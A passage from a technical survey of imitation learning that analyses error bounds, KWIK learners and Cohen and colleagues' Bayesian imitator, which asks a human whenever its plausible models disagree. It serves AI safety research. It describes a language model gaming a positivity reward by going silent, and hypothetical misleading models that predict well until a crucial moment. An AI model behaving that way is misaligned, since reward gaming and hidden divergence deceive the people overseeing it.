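Later work covers more classes, but with a different guarantee. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) bounds the number of queries using the eluder dimension, a measure from Russo and Van Roy (2013). Roughly, this is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but differ noticeably on this one. The dimension is at most |F| − 1 for a finite class F and on the order of d for linear functions of d features.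 The paper bounds regret, which is how much the learner's total error exceeds that of the best possible predictions, so an individual answer may still be wrong.

The eluder dimension can also give true KWIK bounds. A learner can keep every function that fits the observations almost as well as the best one, and reply ⊥ when two of these functions differ by more than ε at the new input. The number of ⊥ replies is at most on the order of the eluder dimension times β²/ε², where β² is how much worse than the best fit a function can be and still be kept. For k models, β² is about ln(k/δ), which gives the noisy union's rate of (k/ε²) ln(k/δ). For linear functions, β² is about d, which gives the confidence ellipsoid's rate of d²/ε². Any other class with a small eluder dimension has a bound of the same form.

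Neural networks are not such a class in general. A single artificial neuron can respond to exactly one pattern of n binary features, so even very small networks include Balsubramani's functions that are positive on just one of 2ⁿ inputs. With 30 features, a KWIK learner may have to reply ⊥ more than a billion times on these functions, even without noise. Taylor and colleagues expected that extending KWIK to neural networks would "very likely require" different statistical assumptions. These would have to rule out either such functions or the long sequences of inputs that make them hard to learn.

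## From accurate probabilities to matching behaviour

Any of the KWIK learners described so far can be used to build an imitator. At each step, the imitator passes the current situation to the learner. If the learner outputs ⊥, the person acts and the learner observes the choice. If the learner outputs a distribution over actions, the imitator draws an action from it and the learner observes nothing. The description of the situation must include everything the person's choice depends on. For instance, if the person tends to avoid the path they took yesterday, it must include yesterday's path.

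*Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar system for robots, Chernova and Veloso's Confidence-Based Autonomy, in which the robot pauses and asks an expert whenever its uncertainty about what to do exceeds a threshold. In experiments by Judah and colleagues, the automatic method for choosing that threshold was quite sensitive to the initial training data. A KWIK imitator avoids this problem because ε and δ determine when it asks. But ε limits the error only at each step, and someone who relies on an imitator usually cares about what it does over a whole day or year.

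### How errors add up over a run

We can compare two runs of H steps, one in which the imitator acts (and sometimes asks) and one in which the person always acts. The history of a run is its sequence of situations and actions. If every answer is within ε of the person's action probabilities in total variation, the distributions of the two histories are at most Hε apart. The proof uses a coupling, which generates both runs from shared randomness so that they stay identical for as long as possible.

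1. Two action distributions p and q overlap by Σ min(p(y), q(y)) = 1 − TV(p, q). With that probability, draw one action from the overlap and use it in both runs. Otherwise, draw the two actions separately from what remains of p and q. Each run still gets its actions with the right probabilities, and the actions differ with probability at most ε.
2. While the histories are identical, the environment can respond to both in the same way, so the next situation is the same. The learner's answer is also the same, because it depends only on the history.
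3. If the learner replies ⊥, the person acts in both runs, and the runs can share the action.
4. The runs therefore separate with probability at most ε at each step, and at most Hε over H steps.

An event can occur in one run and not in the other only if the runs have separated, so its probabilities in the two runs differ by at most Hε. Runs in which the learner's guarantee fails add at most δ to this difference.

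Using the bound takes a lot of data. To keep the total distance over 1,000 steps within 0.05, ignoring δ, ε must be 0.00005. At δ = 0.01, the coin learner then needs ln(200)/(2ε²), or about 1.06 billion tosses. A person who reaches the fork once a day would take 2.9 million years to produce that many.

### When squared errors add up instead

The coupling bound is too pessimistic when the person's choices are close to even. Suppose the person goes left with probability 0.5 and the imitator with probability 0.5016. Over 1,000 days, the imitator goes left on 1.6 more days on average, but chance alone typically moves either count by about 16. The two records are almost impossible to tell apart, but the coupling bound is 1.6, above the largest possible distance of 1.

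KL divergence gives a better bound in this case:

1. The divergence between two distributions over histories is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. The environment adds nothing, because it responds to a given history in the same way in both runs. Queries add nothing either.
2. Near p = ½, an error of ε produces a divergence of about 2ε², so H steps produce at most about 2Hε².
3. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most √(KL/2). The distance between the histories is therefore at most about ε√H.

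For a total distance of 0.05 over 1,000 steps, ε can now be 0.0016, and about 1.06 million samples are enough. The sample size grows in proportion to H instead of H².

When p is not one half, the divergence at each step is about ε²/(2p(1 − p)). Compared with p = 1/2, this raises the bound on the distance by only 9% for the person who goes left 70% of the time, but makes it about five times as large at p = 0.01. Once p is as small as ε, the formula no longer applies. If the person never takes an action and the imitator takes it with probability ε, the divergence KL(p‖q) is about ε rather than ε², and the reverse divergence is infinite. With ε = 0.0016, the imitator has an 80% chance of taking the action at least once in 1,000 steps. A single occurrence proves that the person wasn't acting, so the distance between the histories is also about 0.8, far above ε√H, which is about 0.05.

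Agrawal's bound on the reverse divergence of plain frequencies, 6(n + ln(1/δ))/T, holds even for probabilities near zero, so it avoids this problem. Reverse divergence also adds up over steps, so with two actions, about 7.9 million samples are enough to keep the 1,000-step distance within 0.05.

| Accounting | Samples for one coin | Works for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors of ε add up | 1.06 billion | any probability |
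| Squared errors add up | 1.06 million | probabilities near one half |
| Reverse KL divergence of plain frequencies | 7.9 million | any probability |

For an imitator, it is worth defining the learner's accuracy by KL divergence or Hellinger distance from the start. The learner by Lattimore and colleagues uses Hellinger distance.

### Actions the person never takes

A guarantee in total variation allows a learner to give probability up to ε, at every step, to an action that the person never takes. Plain frequencies give such an action probability zero, but other learners can give it a positive probability. If the right model in a noisy union rules out an action and another model gives it probability ε, the algorithm outputs the midpoint, ε/2. In a linear model, noise in the estimated weights can give turning back a small positive probability on a dry day with a heavy bag, even if the person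 turns back only on rainy days.

At ε = 0.05, an imitator with the largest permitted error is more likely than not to take the forbidden action within 14 steps. At ε = 0.00005, this takes about 13,900 steps. A smaller ε only delays a catastrophic action, and proving that an action is extremely rare takes a huge amount of data. An action with a probability of one in a billion has a 1% chance of never appearing in 4.6 billion choices. But an imitator can avoid an action without knowing whether the person would ever take it.

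To avoid actions the person never takes, the imitator can truncate its estimates by dropping every action with an estimated probability of ε or less and rescaling the rest. This removes all such actions, because an accurate estimate of a zero probability is at most ε. It may also remove any action that the person takes with probability up to 2ε, and the combined probability of the removed actions can be large. Suppose a person takes one action 64% of the time and nine others 4% of the time each. At ε = 0.05, truncating even perfect estimates leaves an imitator that always takes the first action, at a distance of 0.36 from the person.

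Another remedy is to use one-sided estimates. The imitator subtracts ε from each estimate, replaces negative results with zero, and takes each action with the resulting probability. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person the rest of the time. On its own, it never takes an action more often than the person would. The table shows both remedies at ε = 0.05, for estimates within 0.039 of the truth.

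| Action | Person | Estimate | Truncated | One-sided, including queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 70% | 68% | 70.8% | 72.8% |
| Right | 29.9% | 28% | 29.2% | 27.2% |
| Turn back | 0.1% | 2% | 0 | 0.014% |
| Climb the fence | 0 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

With the raw estimate, the imitator turns back 20 times as often as the person does and sometimes climbs the fence. Truncation gets the probabilities of the common actions nearly right but eliminates turning back, which matters if the person does it only when the path is dangerous. With one-sided estimates, the imitator still turns back, but only about a seventh as often as the person does. It also favours left, because it can go left without asking, and when it does ask, the person often chooses left.

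The larger drawback is that the imitator asks on 14% of steps, so the total number of queries has no limit and the KWIK bound no longer applies. Queries become rarer if the learner uses these extra observations to narrow its margins. If the margins shrink like 1/√N after N queries, the number of queries grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of steps. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's Bayesian imitator also combines low estimates with queries.

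### Why early theory assumed predictable experts

Imitation learning theorists usually call the demonstrator an expert and measure success by reward, which the learner never sees. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proposed training the learner over several episodes while control passes gradually from the expert's policy to the learned one. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, summarize the basic result behind such reductions. If the expert is deterministic and the learner guesses its action wrongly with probability ε, the learner loses at most on the order of εH² in reward over H steps. This is because the learner makes a mistake in an episode with probability at most Hε, and after one mistake it may not recover in the remaining steps, losing up to H in reward.

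A random expert has no single right action to predict. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, formally allow random experts, but they assume a deterministic apprentice that predicts the expert's actions with an error of at most ε. They prove that this assumption forces the expert to be nearly deterministic. With an error of 1%, for example, the expert must take the apprentice's action at least 90% of the time in at least 90% of situations. At the fork, such an apprentice has an error of at least 30%. Even in a one-step episode, the guarantee then allows a loss of 2√0.3 ≈ 1.1 times the maximum reward, which is more than the apprentice could lose.

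Syed and Schapire point out that this may not matter if we only want reward. An optimal expert might choose between two actions with equal probability, which would give any deterministic apprentice an error of at least 50%. But both actions must then be optimal, so an apprentice that always takes the same one gets just as much reward. This argument doesn't apply to the travel agency, because its clients want the variety itself.

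For random experts, the coupling bound and a reward of up to H give a loss on the order of H²ε when the total variation error is ε per step. Rajaraman and colleagues found this bound too loose, because estimates of action distributions converge slowly in total variation. They analysed a learner that chooses actions at their recorded frequencies in each situation. With N recorded episodes and |S| situations, its expected loss is at most on the order of |S|H² ln(N)/N, however many actions there are.

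That rate is faster than the 1/√N at which frequencies converge, because the expected loss averages over the data the learner might have received. Suppose the learner has seen the person at the fork only once and always repeats the choice it saw. Among many such learners, 70% always go left, so on average they match the person exactly. But KWIK requires the individual learner to be close to the person's mix of lefts and rights, and none of these learners is.

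### Log loss and whole episodes

A guarantee for each individual imitator needs a different argument. Behaviour cloning fits a policy to recorded episodes without asking the expert further questions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* analyses the method with logarithmic loss and shows that, if the expert's policy is one of |Π| candidates, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole episodes is at most on the order of ln(|Π|/δ)/n after n episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ.

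The length of an episode doesn't appear in this bound. The log loss of an episode is the sum of the losses on its actions, which equals the negative logarithm of their joint probability. The environment's contribution to an episode's probability is the same for every candidate policy, so minimizing the loss selects the policy under which the recorded episodes are most likely. Each episode can therefore be treated as a single observation, and standard results on maximum likelihood apply.

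With 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.01 and a target distance of 0.05, the formula gives about 4,600 episodes, ignoring constants. If each episode has 1,000 steps, that is 4.6 million choices, close to the 7.9 million needed for one coin under reverse KL divergence. The two figures are close because both calculations add up squared distances rather than the distances themselves.

A random expert's reward is still harder to match than a deterministic expert's. With a deterministic expert, the learner's loss in reward is proportional to the squared Hellinger distance and shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of episodes, but with a random expert it can be proportional to the unsquared distance and shrink like 1/√n. If the total reward can be as large as H, keeping the loss below a fixed amount can then require a number of episodes proportional to H². *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* also finds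 that letting the learner question the expert does not generally reduce the number of episodes needed.

### Accuracy over episodes and accuracy at every step

The guarantee for cloning covers episodes that arise in the same way as the recorded ones. Suppose a situation occurs in one episode in 1,000. The 4,600 recordings contain it about five times, so the imitator may have badly wrong probabilities there. This barely affects the guarantee, because the situation adds at most about 0.001 to the distance between episodes. But if the environment later changes and the situation arises every day, cloning offers no guarantee for it.

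A KWIK imitator would reply ⊥ in that situation until it had enough observations, and its accuracy wouldn't depend on how often the situation came up. But it would need as many observations of rare situations as of common ones, even if the rare ones hardly affected the outcome.

But small errors at each step can add up to a detectable difference over a long run. An imitator that goes left with probability 0.5016 instead of 0.5 is hard to detect after 1,000 steps. After a million steps, it will have gone left about 1,600 more times than the person would on average, while chance typically shifts the count by only about 500. To stay close to the person indefinitely, the imitator would need to keep the sum of its squared errors small. It would have to keep learning, whereas a learner with a fixed ε and a finite KWIK bound eventually stops.

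### What asking adds

Recent work finds advantages for interactive learners by changing how it measures labelling effort or what the learner must recover. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts labelled states instead of episodes, much as a KWIK bound counts individual queries. The learner runs its current policy, picks one state at random from the resulting episode, and queries the expert for the action to take there. After N such queries, its loss is at most on the order of μH ln(B)/N, where B is the number of candidate policies and μ is the most reward a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. The corresponding bound for cloning with N labelled states has the total reward R in place of μ.

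Asking the expert therefore helps most when mistakes are easy to recover from. If an interactive label costs C times as much as a recorded one, the advantage remains as long as C is well below R/μ. In simulated robot control, the interactive learner matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. However, the theorem requires a deterministic expert, so one answer is enough to learn what the expert does in that state.

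A learner imitating a random expert must also decide which randomness to copy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who follows a good policy but draws actions from some other distribution a fraction η of the time. The learner has to recover the good policy. If it has only recordings, it may need a number of episodes that grows like (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is the number of steps in each episode. With η = 0.05, this factor is about 190 for 100 steps and 2 × 10²² for 1,000. Only 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain no errors, so the learner rarely sees the later steps of an error-free run.

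If the learner can instead ask about states it reaches itself, on the order of H² rounds are enough. Sriraman and colleagues tested this with a small language model learning to add 31 numbers modulo 7 in explicit steps. The teacher had a 20% chance of making an error on each token, and after its first error it produced only random tokens. Two learners based on the theory reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and two standard interactive methods learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions.

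For a random expert, these results assume that the learner knows how often errors occur and how they are distributed. Without that knowledge, the paper's guarantee covers only a deterministic policy with errors that are not too frequent and don't concentrate on one action. Someone who means to go right 30% of the time produces the same data as someone who always means to go left but goes right by mistake 30% of the time. A KWIK imitator copies both in the same way, so it reproduces the second person's mistakes too.

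*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes the imitator closest to one built on KWIK. The imitator learns from recorded episodes in one environment and then acts in another, where it can hand control to the expert. It compares its policy with a small set of rival policies that also fit the recordings. For each rival, it keeps a running total of the squared Hellinger distance between their action distributions at each step, and it hands over once any total exceeds a budget θ. Up to the handover, the total variation distance between the imitator and the expert is at most √(2θ), plus a term for cases in which the comparison with the rivals triggers the handover too late.

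This budget covers the whole run, whereas a KWIK learner applies its threshold to each step separately. With θ = 0.00125, √(2θ) is again 0.05, and the imitator can differ from a rival by 0.0016 near p = ½ for about 1,000 steps before handing over. But it hands over on the second step where it gives probability 0.0016 to an action that a rival rules out. The rule therefore allows small errors between common actions for much longer than errors of the same size on actions a rival rules out.

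This rule was tested in the video game Space Invaders, with an expert that acted randomly and a harder mode as the new environment. It closed 68% of the gap between plain imitation and the expert while handing over in at most 5% of episodes in the training environment. With the same rivals, a rule that counted disagreements about the most likely action closed only 4% of the gap.

Goel and colleagues don't limit how often the imitator hands over in the new environment, so it could hand over in nearly every episode. A KWIK bound limits the number of queries in any environment, and a KWIK imitator learns from each query and takes control again. Goel and colleagues' method also needs recordings of the states the expert visits in the new environment. For random experts, they prove that any learner restricted to policies in its class needs on the order of ln|Π|/ε³ labelled episodes to keep both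 the handover rate in training and the loss in the new environment below ε.

### Matching the distribution of outcomes

An imitator can match how often a person takes each action and still produce different outcomes. Suppose someone tosses a coin every Monday and then goes left all week or right all week. An imitator that tosses a new coin each day goes left just as often, but only one week in 64 is all left or all right. The coupling bound doesn't apply to this imitator, because its input doesn't include the earlier choices in the week.

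Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, study this problem for experts with a particular attitude to risk, such as investors. They aim to match the distribution of the expert's total reward, not just its average. They give a three-step example in which no policy without memory can do this. Remembering the total reward so far is enough, however, and rounding that total keeps the number of cases manageable. In KWIK terms, the rounded total becomes part of the input.

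They measure error in Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of outcomes would have to shift to become the other. Total variation treats any two different totals as completely distinct, however close they are, and can require exponentially many recordings. With 11 situations and seven steps, 999,999 recorded episodes can still leave an expected distance of at least 0.18, even if the learner knows the environment and the rewards perfectly. This is consistent with the bound for cloning, because ln|Π| grows exponentially with the number of steps when policies have unrestricted memory.

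Matching outcomes can also make an imitator take actions that the expert never takes. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the expert always takes a "green" action that leads to either of two states with equal probability. If the second state happens to appear more often in the recordings, a learner that tries to match those frequencies will sometimes take a "red" action in that state to stay there longer. Cloning would correctly take the green action every time.

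With N recordings of H steps each, the worst-case loss of reward is on the order of H/√N for matching frequencies and H²/N for cloning. Swamy and colleagues reduce it to the smaller of H^(3/2)/N and H/√N, up to logarithms, by replaying the recorded actions many times in a simulator. This averages out the random variation in where the environment sent the expert, so the learner has less reason to take the red action.

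## A Bayesian imitator that acts on the lowest plausible probability

The one-sided method described earlier subtracts a fixed margin from every estimate to keep the imitator from taking an action too often. Cohen and colleagues' imitator instead keeps a list of candidate models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. It queries the person with the remaining probability. It learns during a single run that never restarts. Cohen and colleagues point out that earlier theory covered only environments that restart, such as one where a driver gets a new car after every crash.

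### How the imitator decides

The list of models can be finite or countably infinite. Each model gives probabilities for the person's next action, based on the whole history so far, and each has a prior weight. The weights add up to 1, and w stands for the weight of the true model. At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probabilities the model gave to the person's past choices, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These are the posterior weights. The imitator's own actions don't count, because they reveal nothing about the person.
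2. It ranks the models by posterior weight. A model is a "top model" if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1, in advance.
3. For each action a, it finds m(a), the lowest probability that any top model gives to a.
4. It takes each action a with probability m(a). With the remaining probability, θ = 1 − Σ m(a), it queries the person.

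If the top models agree exactly, θ is zero. There are never more than 1/α top models. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious, because it keeps more top models and so queries for longer.

Suppose there are two models of the person at the fork. The true one gives left a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.4. Both start with a weight of ½, and α is 0.01.

| | Left | Right | Query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
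| True model | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Other model | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Imitator acting alone | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Imitator and person together | 0.61 | 0.39 | |

On its own, the imitator goes neither left nor right more often than the person would. As with the one-sided estimates, the queries push some combined probabilities above the person's. Here the probability of going right rises from 0.3 to 0.39. As long as the true model is a top model, the combined probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the person's, or 1.3 times in this example.

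Each time the person goes left, the odds in favour of the true model rise by a factor of 1.75, and each time the person goes right, they halve. The imitator discards the other model when the odds pass 99 to 1. This takes about 26 queries on average, spread over nearly 90 steps. From then on, the imitator goes left with probability 0.7 and never asks again. The chance that it discards the true model instead is at most 1 in 99. It would then go left 40% of the time forever, because it would have no reason to ask.

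### The travel agency experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of their travel agency. The employee recommends restaurants to three clients, and each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features. For each client and feature, the probability of "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 12 unknown probabilities and 3¹² = 531,441 models. The first client needs a recommendation on a quarter of the steps and the other two on a sixteenth each, so only three steps in eight require a recommendation.

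Over 20 runs with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. About 12,288 of the steps required a choice, so the imitator queried on about 4% of those.

At first the imitator asks almost every time. Any combination that includes a "no" has probability zero under some model, so the only recommendation the imitator can make without asking is "yes" to everything, with probability (1/3)⁴ = 1/81. By step 1,000 of one run, the second client's queries had provided 44 observations. The combination no, yes, no, yes had a true probability of 2/9, but the imitator used 1/9 because one top model still gave it that value, even though the evidence favoured the truth over that model by about four million to one. The same calculation for the other combinations gives a query probability of about 63% for that client.

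The imitator kept asking because α is small. If the true probability of a feature is 1/3 and a model gives 2/3, each observation either doubles or halves the odds in favour of the truth, and doubling is twice as likely. On average, the odds therefore double about once every three observations. Reaching 10¹⁴ to 1 takes 47 doublings, or about 140 observations. The slowest of a client's features usually takes about 170, so three clients need roughly 500 queries, close to the measured average.

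A coin learner could solve the same problem by estimating each probability to within 1/6 and rounding to the nearest of the three possible values. If all the models start with equal weight, the chance that Cohen and colleagues' imitator ever loses the true one is at most α/w = 10⁻¹⁴ × 531,441, or about 5.3 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing that failure probability among 12 coin learners, Hoeffding's inequality gives

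T = 18 ln(24/(5.3 × 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 401

observations per client, since each recommendation shows all four features, and about 1,200 in total. A sharper inequality would reduce the 401 only to about 366. Most of the Bayesian imitator's saving comes from stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

The two counts rest on different assumptions, however. The Bayesian imitator needs the true model to be on its list, whereas the coin learner uses its list of possible values only for rounding and would also estimate probabilities not on the list to within 1/6. The coin learner's 1,200 is a limit for every run, and 487 is an average over 20 runs.

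### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume that the true model is on the list. Theorem 1 limits the querying. If θ_t is the query probability at step t and |A| is the number of actions, then over an endless run

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ S,  where S = |A|(24/w + 12)/α³

The proof starts from the case in which a learner sees every choice the person makes:

1. Take the average of the top n models' predictions, weighted by posterior weight. Its squared errors add up to at most 6/w + 3 on average, however long the run.
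2. The prediction of the nth model can be worked out from the averages for n and n − 1 models. If that model holds a share of at least α of the combined weight, its squared errors add up to at most (24/w + 12)/α².
3. There are at most 1/α top models at a time, so their squared errors together add up to at most (24/w + 12)/α³. This also covers the gap between each action's true probability and its lowest estimate.
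4. The query probability is the sum of these gaps over all actions. Squaring the sum costs at most a factor of |A|.
5. The imitator sees the person's choice only with probability θ_t, so each squared term counts with weight θ_t. This turns the squares into cubes.

The travel agency has 17 actions (the 16 combinations and doing nothing), so S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Since no probability θ_t exceeds 1, the sum of their cubes over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The expected number of queries is the sum of the θ_t, so the measured average suggests that the sum of their cubes was at most about 487. The bound is too large by a factor of more than 10⁴⁷.

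Theorem 2 is much tighter. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model is a top model at every step. The reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight starts at 1/w and never rises on average, so the chance that the weight ever falls to α or below is at most α/w. The same argument made it safe to check a likelihood ratio after every choice.

The third theorem concerns accuracy. If the true model is always a top model, every m(a) is at or below the person's probability p(a), and the shortfalls add up to exactly θ_t. The imitator's own probabilities therefore converge to the person's as the querying dies down:

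E[Σ_t (Σ_a |m(a) − p(a)|)³] ≤ S/(1 − α/w)

This average, like the divergence in Theorem 4, is conditional on the true model always being a top model.

Theorem 4 compares whole histories. After t steps, the KL divergence from the imitator's histories to the person's is at most

(St²)^(1/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w)

This is the reverse divergence. The bound grows in proportion to t^(2/3), so the divergence per step goes to zero, but the total may keep growing. The bound is loose partly because the proof allows a divergence of up to θ_t at each step. In the two-model example, θ is 0.3 but the actual divergence is only 0.018.

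Theorem 5 covers events that would be unlikely if the person acted. Let p be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the person always acts, and let x = St²/(27p). With the imitator in charge, the probability that the event happens while the true model has always been a top model is at most

St²/(ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³

The bound depends on the logarithm of p, so when p is extremely small, squaring it divides the bound only by about eight. The difficulty is that the factors 1 + θ multiply from step to step, and a rare event might coincide with an unusually long spell of querying. For the travel agency's 32,768 steps, the bound falls below 1 only if p is below about 10 to the power of −2.7 × 10¹⁹.

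The guarantee is much better for events that the person would never cause. If the true model is a top model and gives an action probability zero, the minimum is also zero, so the imitator never takes that action. For example, the chance that the imitator ever sends clients who insist on a Michelin star to a restaurant without one is at most 5.3 × 10⁻⁹, however long it runs.

Theorems 4 and 5 also require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that the environment and the person respond to an action in the same way whether the person or the imitator chose it. A client who resents automated recommendations would violate this condition.

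### How this differs from KWIK

A KWIK learner either answers a question or replies ⊥, but this imitator may do either in the same situation, depending on a random draw. Suppose two top models differ only in the probability that the person turns back, which is 1% in one and zero in the other. The imitator queries on 1% of steps and never turns back on its own. A noisy union with ε = 0.05 would answer without asking, and an imitator using its answer would turn back 0.5% of the time even if the person never did.

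The imitator also has no fixed ε below which it ignores disagreements. Its errors shrink over time, but it may never stop asking. Suppose the true model always gives left a probability of 0.5, and the other model gives it 0.5 + 0.2/√t at step t. As long as both are top models, the query probability is 0.2/√t, which gives about 400 queries in the first million steps and 4,000 in the first hundred million. Because the models become more alike, the queries in an endless run provide a total of only about 0.04 nats of evidence on average, while dropping the wrong model at α = 0.01 takes 4.6 nats. The imitator will therefore almost certainly keep asking forever. This is consistent with Theorem 1, because the cubes of the query probabilities add up to only about 0.02. The noisy union would stop asking after 15 steps, when the two predictions come within 0.05 of each other.

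S also depends on the prior weight w of the true model, whereas KWIK bounds for a list of models depend on the number of models. To keep the failure probability α/w fixed, the designer must reduce α in proportion to w, so S grows like 1/w⁴. With 100 equally weighted models, two actions and a failure probability of 5%, Theorem 1 bounds the expected number of steps with a query probability of at least 0.1 by 3.9 × 10¹⁶. The corresponding k-meteorologists bound, at ε = 0.1, was about 15.5 million replies of ⊥.

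### What a low prior costs

Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on the prior a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They also note that in practice the true demonstrator will rarely match any model exactly, and that choosing α requires an estimate of w, which they have no general method for obtaining. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w.

They suggest letting the person act for the first N steps and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If each new choice ruled out models holding half the remaining weight, the true model's weight would double every time, and 20 choices could raise it from one in a million to near certainty. But if the observations rule out the wrong models one at a time, as in the worst case for the k-meteorologists, the true model's weight rises very slowly. Even if the first N steps bring w close to 1, the bound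 in Theorem 1 is still loose. With α = 0.01 and the travel agency's 17 actions, S is about 600 million.

Some dependence on the prior is unavoidable. Paul Christiano gave an example in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 post about the algorithm. The example has N models and N decisions, one per day, and even the person is deterministic. On most days, one wrong model predicts a different action from all the others. On one day, which nobody knows in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action and only the true model predicts a different one. The imitator can't tell whether the one model that differs is right, so it has to query the person every day. The number of queries therefore grows like 1/w, and Christiano thought that the w of a realistic model could be smaller than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

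Cohen agreed that the rate can't be better than 1/w in this example and that the proven bound is worse, but considered the example unrealistic because each early observation should rule out a large share of the models. After that, the important quantity is the ratio of the weight on misleading models, which predict well until some crucial moment, to the weight on the true one. Cohen expected this ratio to be small, because a misleading model has to compute the correct predictions and also when to depart from them, which should make it more complex. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. A short program might generate a longer one that predicts the person, and the short program would then have more prior weight than its output. If specifying the true model took 100 bits more than specifying a misleading one, the ratio would be about 2¹⁰⁰.

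For the deterministic case, Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that depends on this ratio. Suppose the misleading models have total weight at most M and the true model has weight at least w. With two possible actions, the imitator acts on its own if all the surviving models agree, or if the models predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than M. Otherwise, it asks.

Each query roughly halves the surviving weight while that weight is well above M. After that, each query removes at least one model with a weight of at least w. The total is about log(1/M) + M/w queries. With M = 10⁻⁴ and w = 10⁻⁶, that is a little over 100 queries, compared with a million if the total were 1/w.

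Christiano accepted the argument for people who act deterministically. He guessed that random behaviour would require about (M/w)² queries, or 10,000 in this example, because a misleading model could then shift probabilities slightly instead of making outright errors. Cohen was less sure that the result would extend to random behaviour. Probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum, as they do when two models slowly become more alike.

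Evan Hubinger raised the more practical objection that machine learning usually finds one neural network by local search rather than producing a ranked list of models. Two of the algorithm's inventors, Cohen and Hutter, have since become more optimistic about imitation in general. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they examine six arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think these arguments are mistaken.

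### Later uses of the minimum

Developers who train a language model to earn rewards often limit its KL divergence from an imitator of human text, to stop it from pursuing reward in ways that people never would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail if the imitator uses a weighted average of models. In an unfamiliar situation, the average has to give some probability to actions that the person would never take, and a reward-seeking system can exploit them.

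In one experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned rewards when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. It could diverge from the original model by up to 20 nats per conversation, and it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral. Most of the divergence came at the start, since silence is easy to predict once it has begun. An automated judge rated the original model's teaching better 89% of the time.

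Using the lowest probability among the top models closes this gap in theory. If the true model is a top model, the minimum never exceeds the person's own probability, so a limit on the divergence from the minimum also limits the divergence from the person. Because the minimum probabilities don't add up to 1, the system must sometimes ask for help. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* doesn't include an experiment with this version, because it is still an open question how to approximate it with a practical amount of computation. The paper suggests an ensemble of models might help, but cautions against relying on one where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

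The set of top models can also be used to warn of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same rule to theories of how the world works, and proves that the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight. As long as the true theory is in the set, the real probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability given by any theory in the set.

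*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses a related rule to combine k models, at least s of which are safe. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. It makes up to R draws and abstains if it rejects them all. With s = 1 and R = 1, it produces each output with the lowest probability that any model gives it, just as Cohen and colleagues' imitator does with its top models.

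More attempts reduce abstention but weaken the protection. With the two models at the fork, three attempts lower the chance of abstaining from 30% to 2.7%, but the algorithm turns right about 42% of the time, compared with the person's 30%. With R attempts, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap so little that the algorithm abstains often. The algorithm also doesn't learn from abstaining, whereas Cohen and colleagues' imitator learns more about which model is correct from each query.

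Plaut and colleagues avoid posteriors because a Bayesian learner needs a prior that at least approximately includes the truth and a posterior it can compute. They assume instead that what a mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even then, in the worst case, any algorithm whose queries become rare is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, both the query rate and the additional risk can go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn rewards where some actions can't be undone, and the query rate still goes to zero. Neither method is designed to reproduce how often a person makes each choice.

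## Telling randomness from ignorance in trained neural networks

The KWIK learners and Cohen and colleagues' imitator use an explicit set of hypotheses to determine when to ask. An imitator built on a neural network usually has no such set. It trains on recorded choices, often one per situation, and outputs a probability for each action. As with a coin, a probability of 0.5 may mean that the network has learned that the person takes the action half the time, or that it hasn't learned how often the person takes it.

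### Why one response per input is not enough

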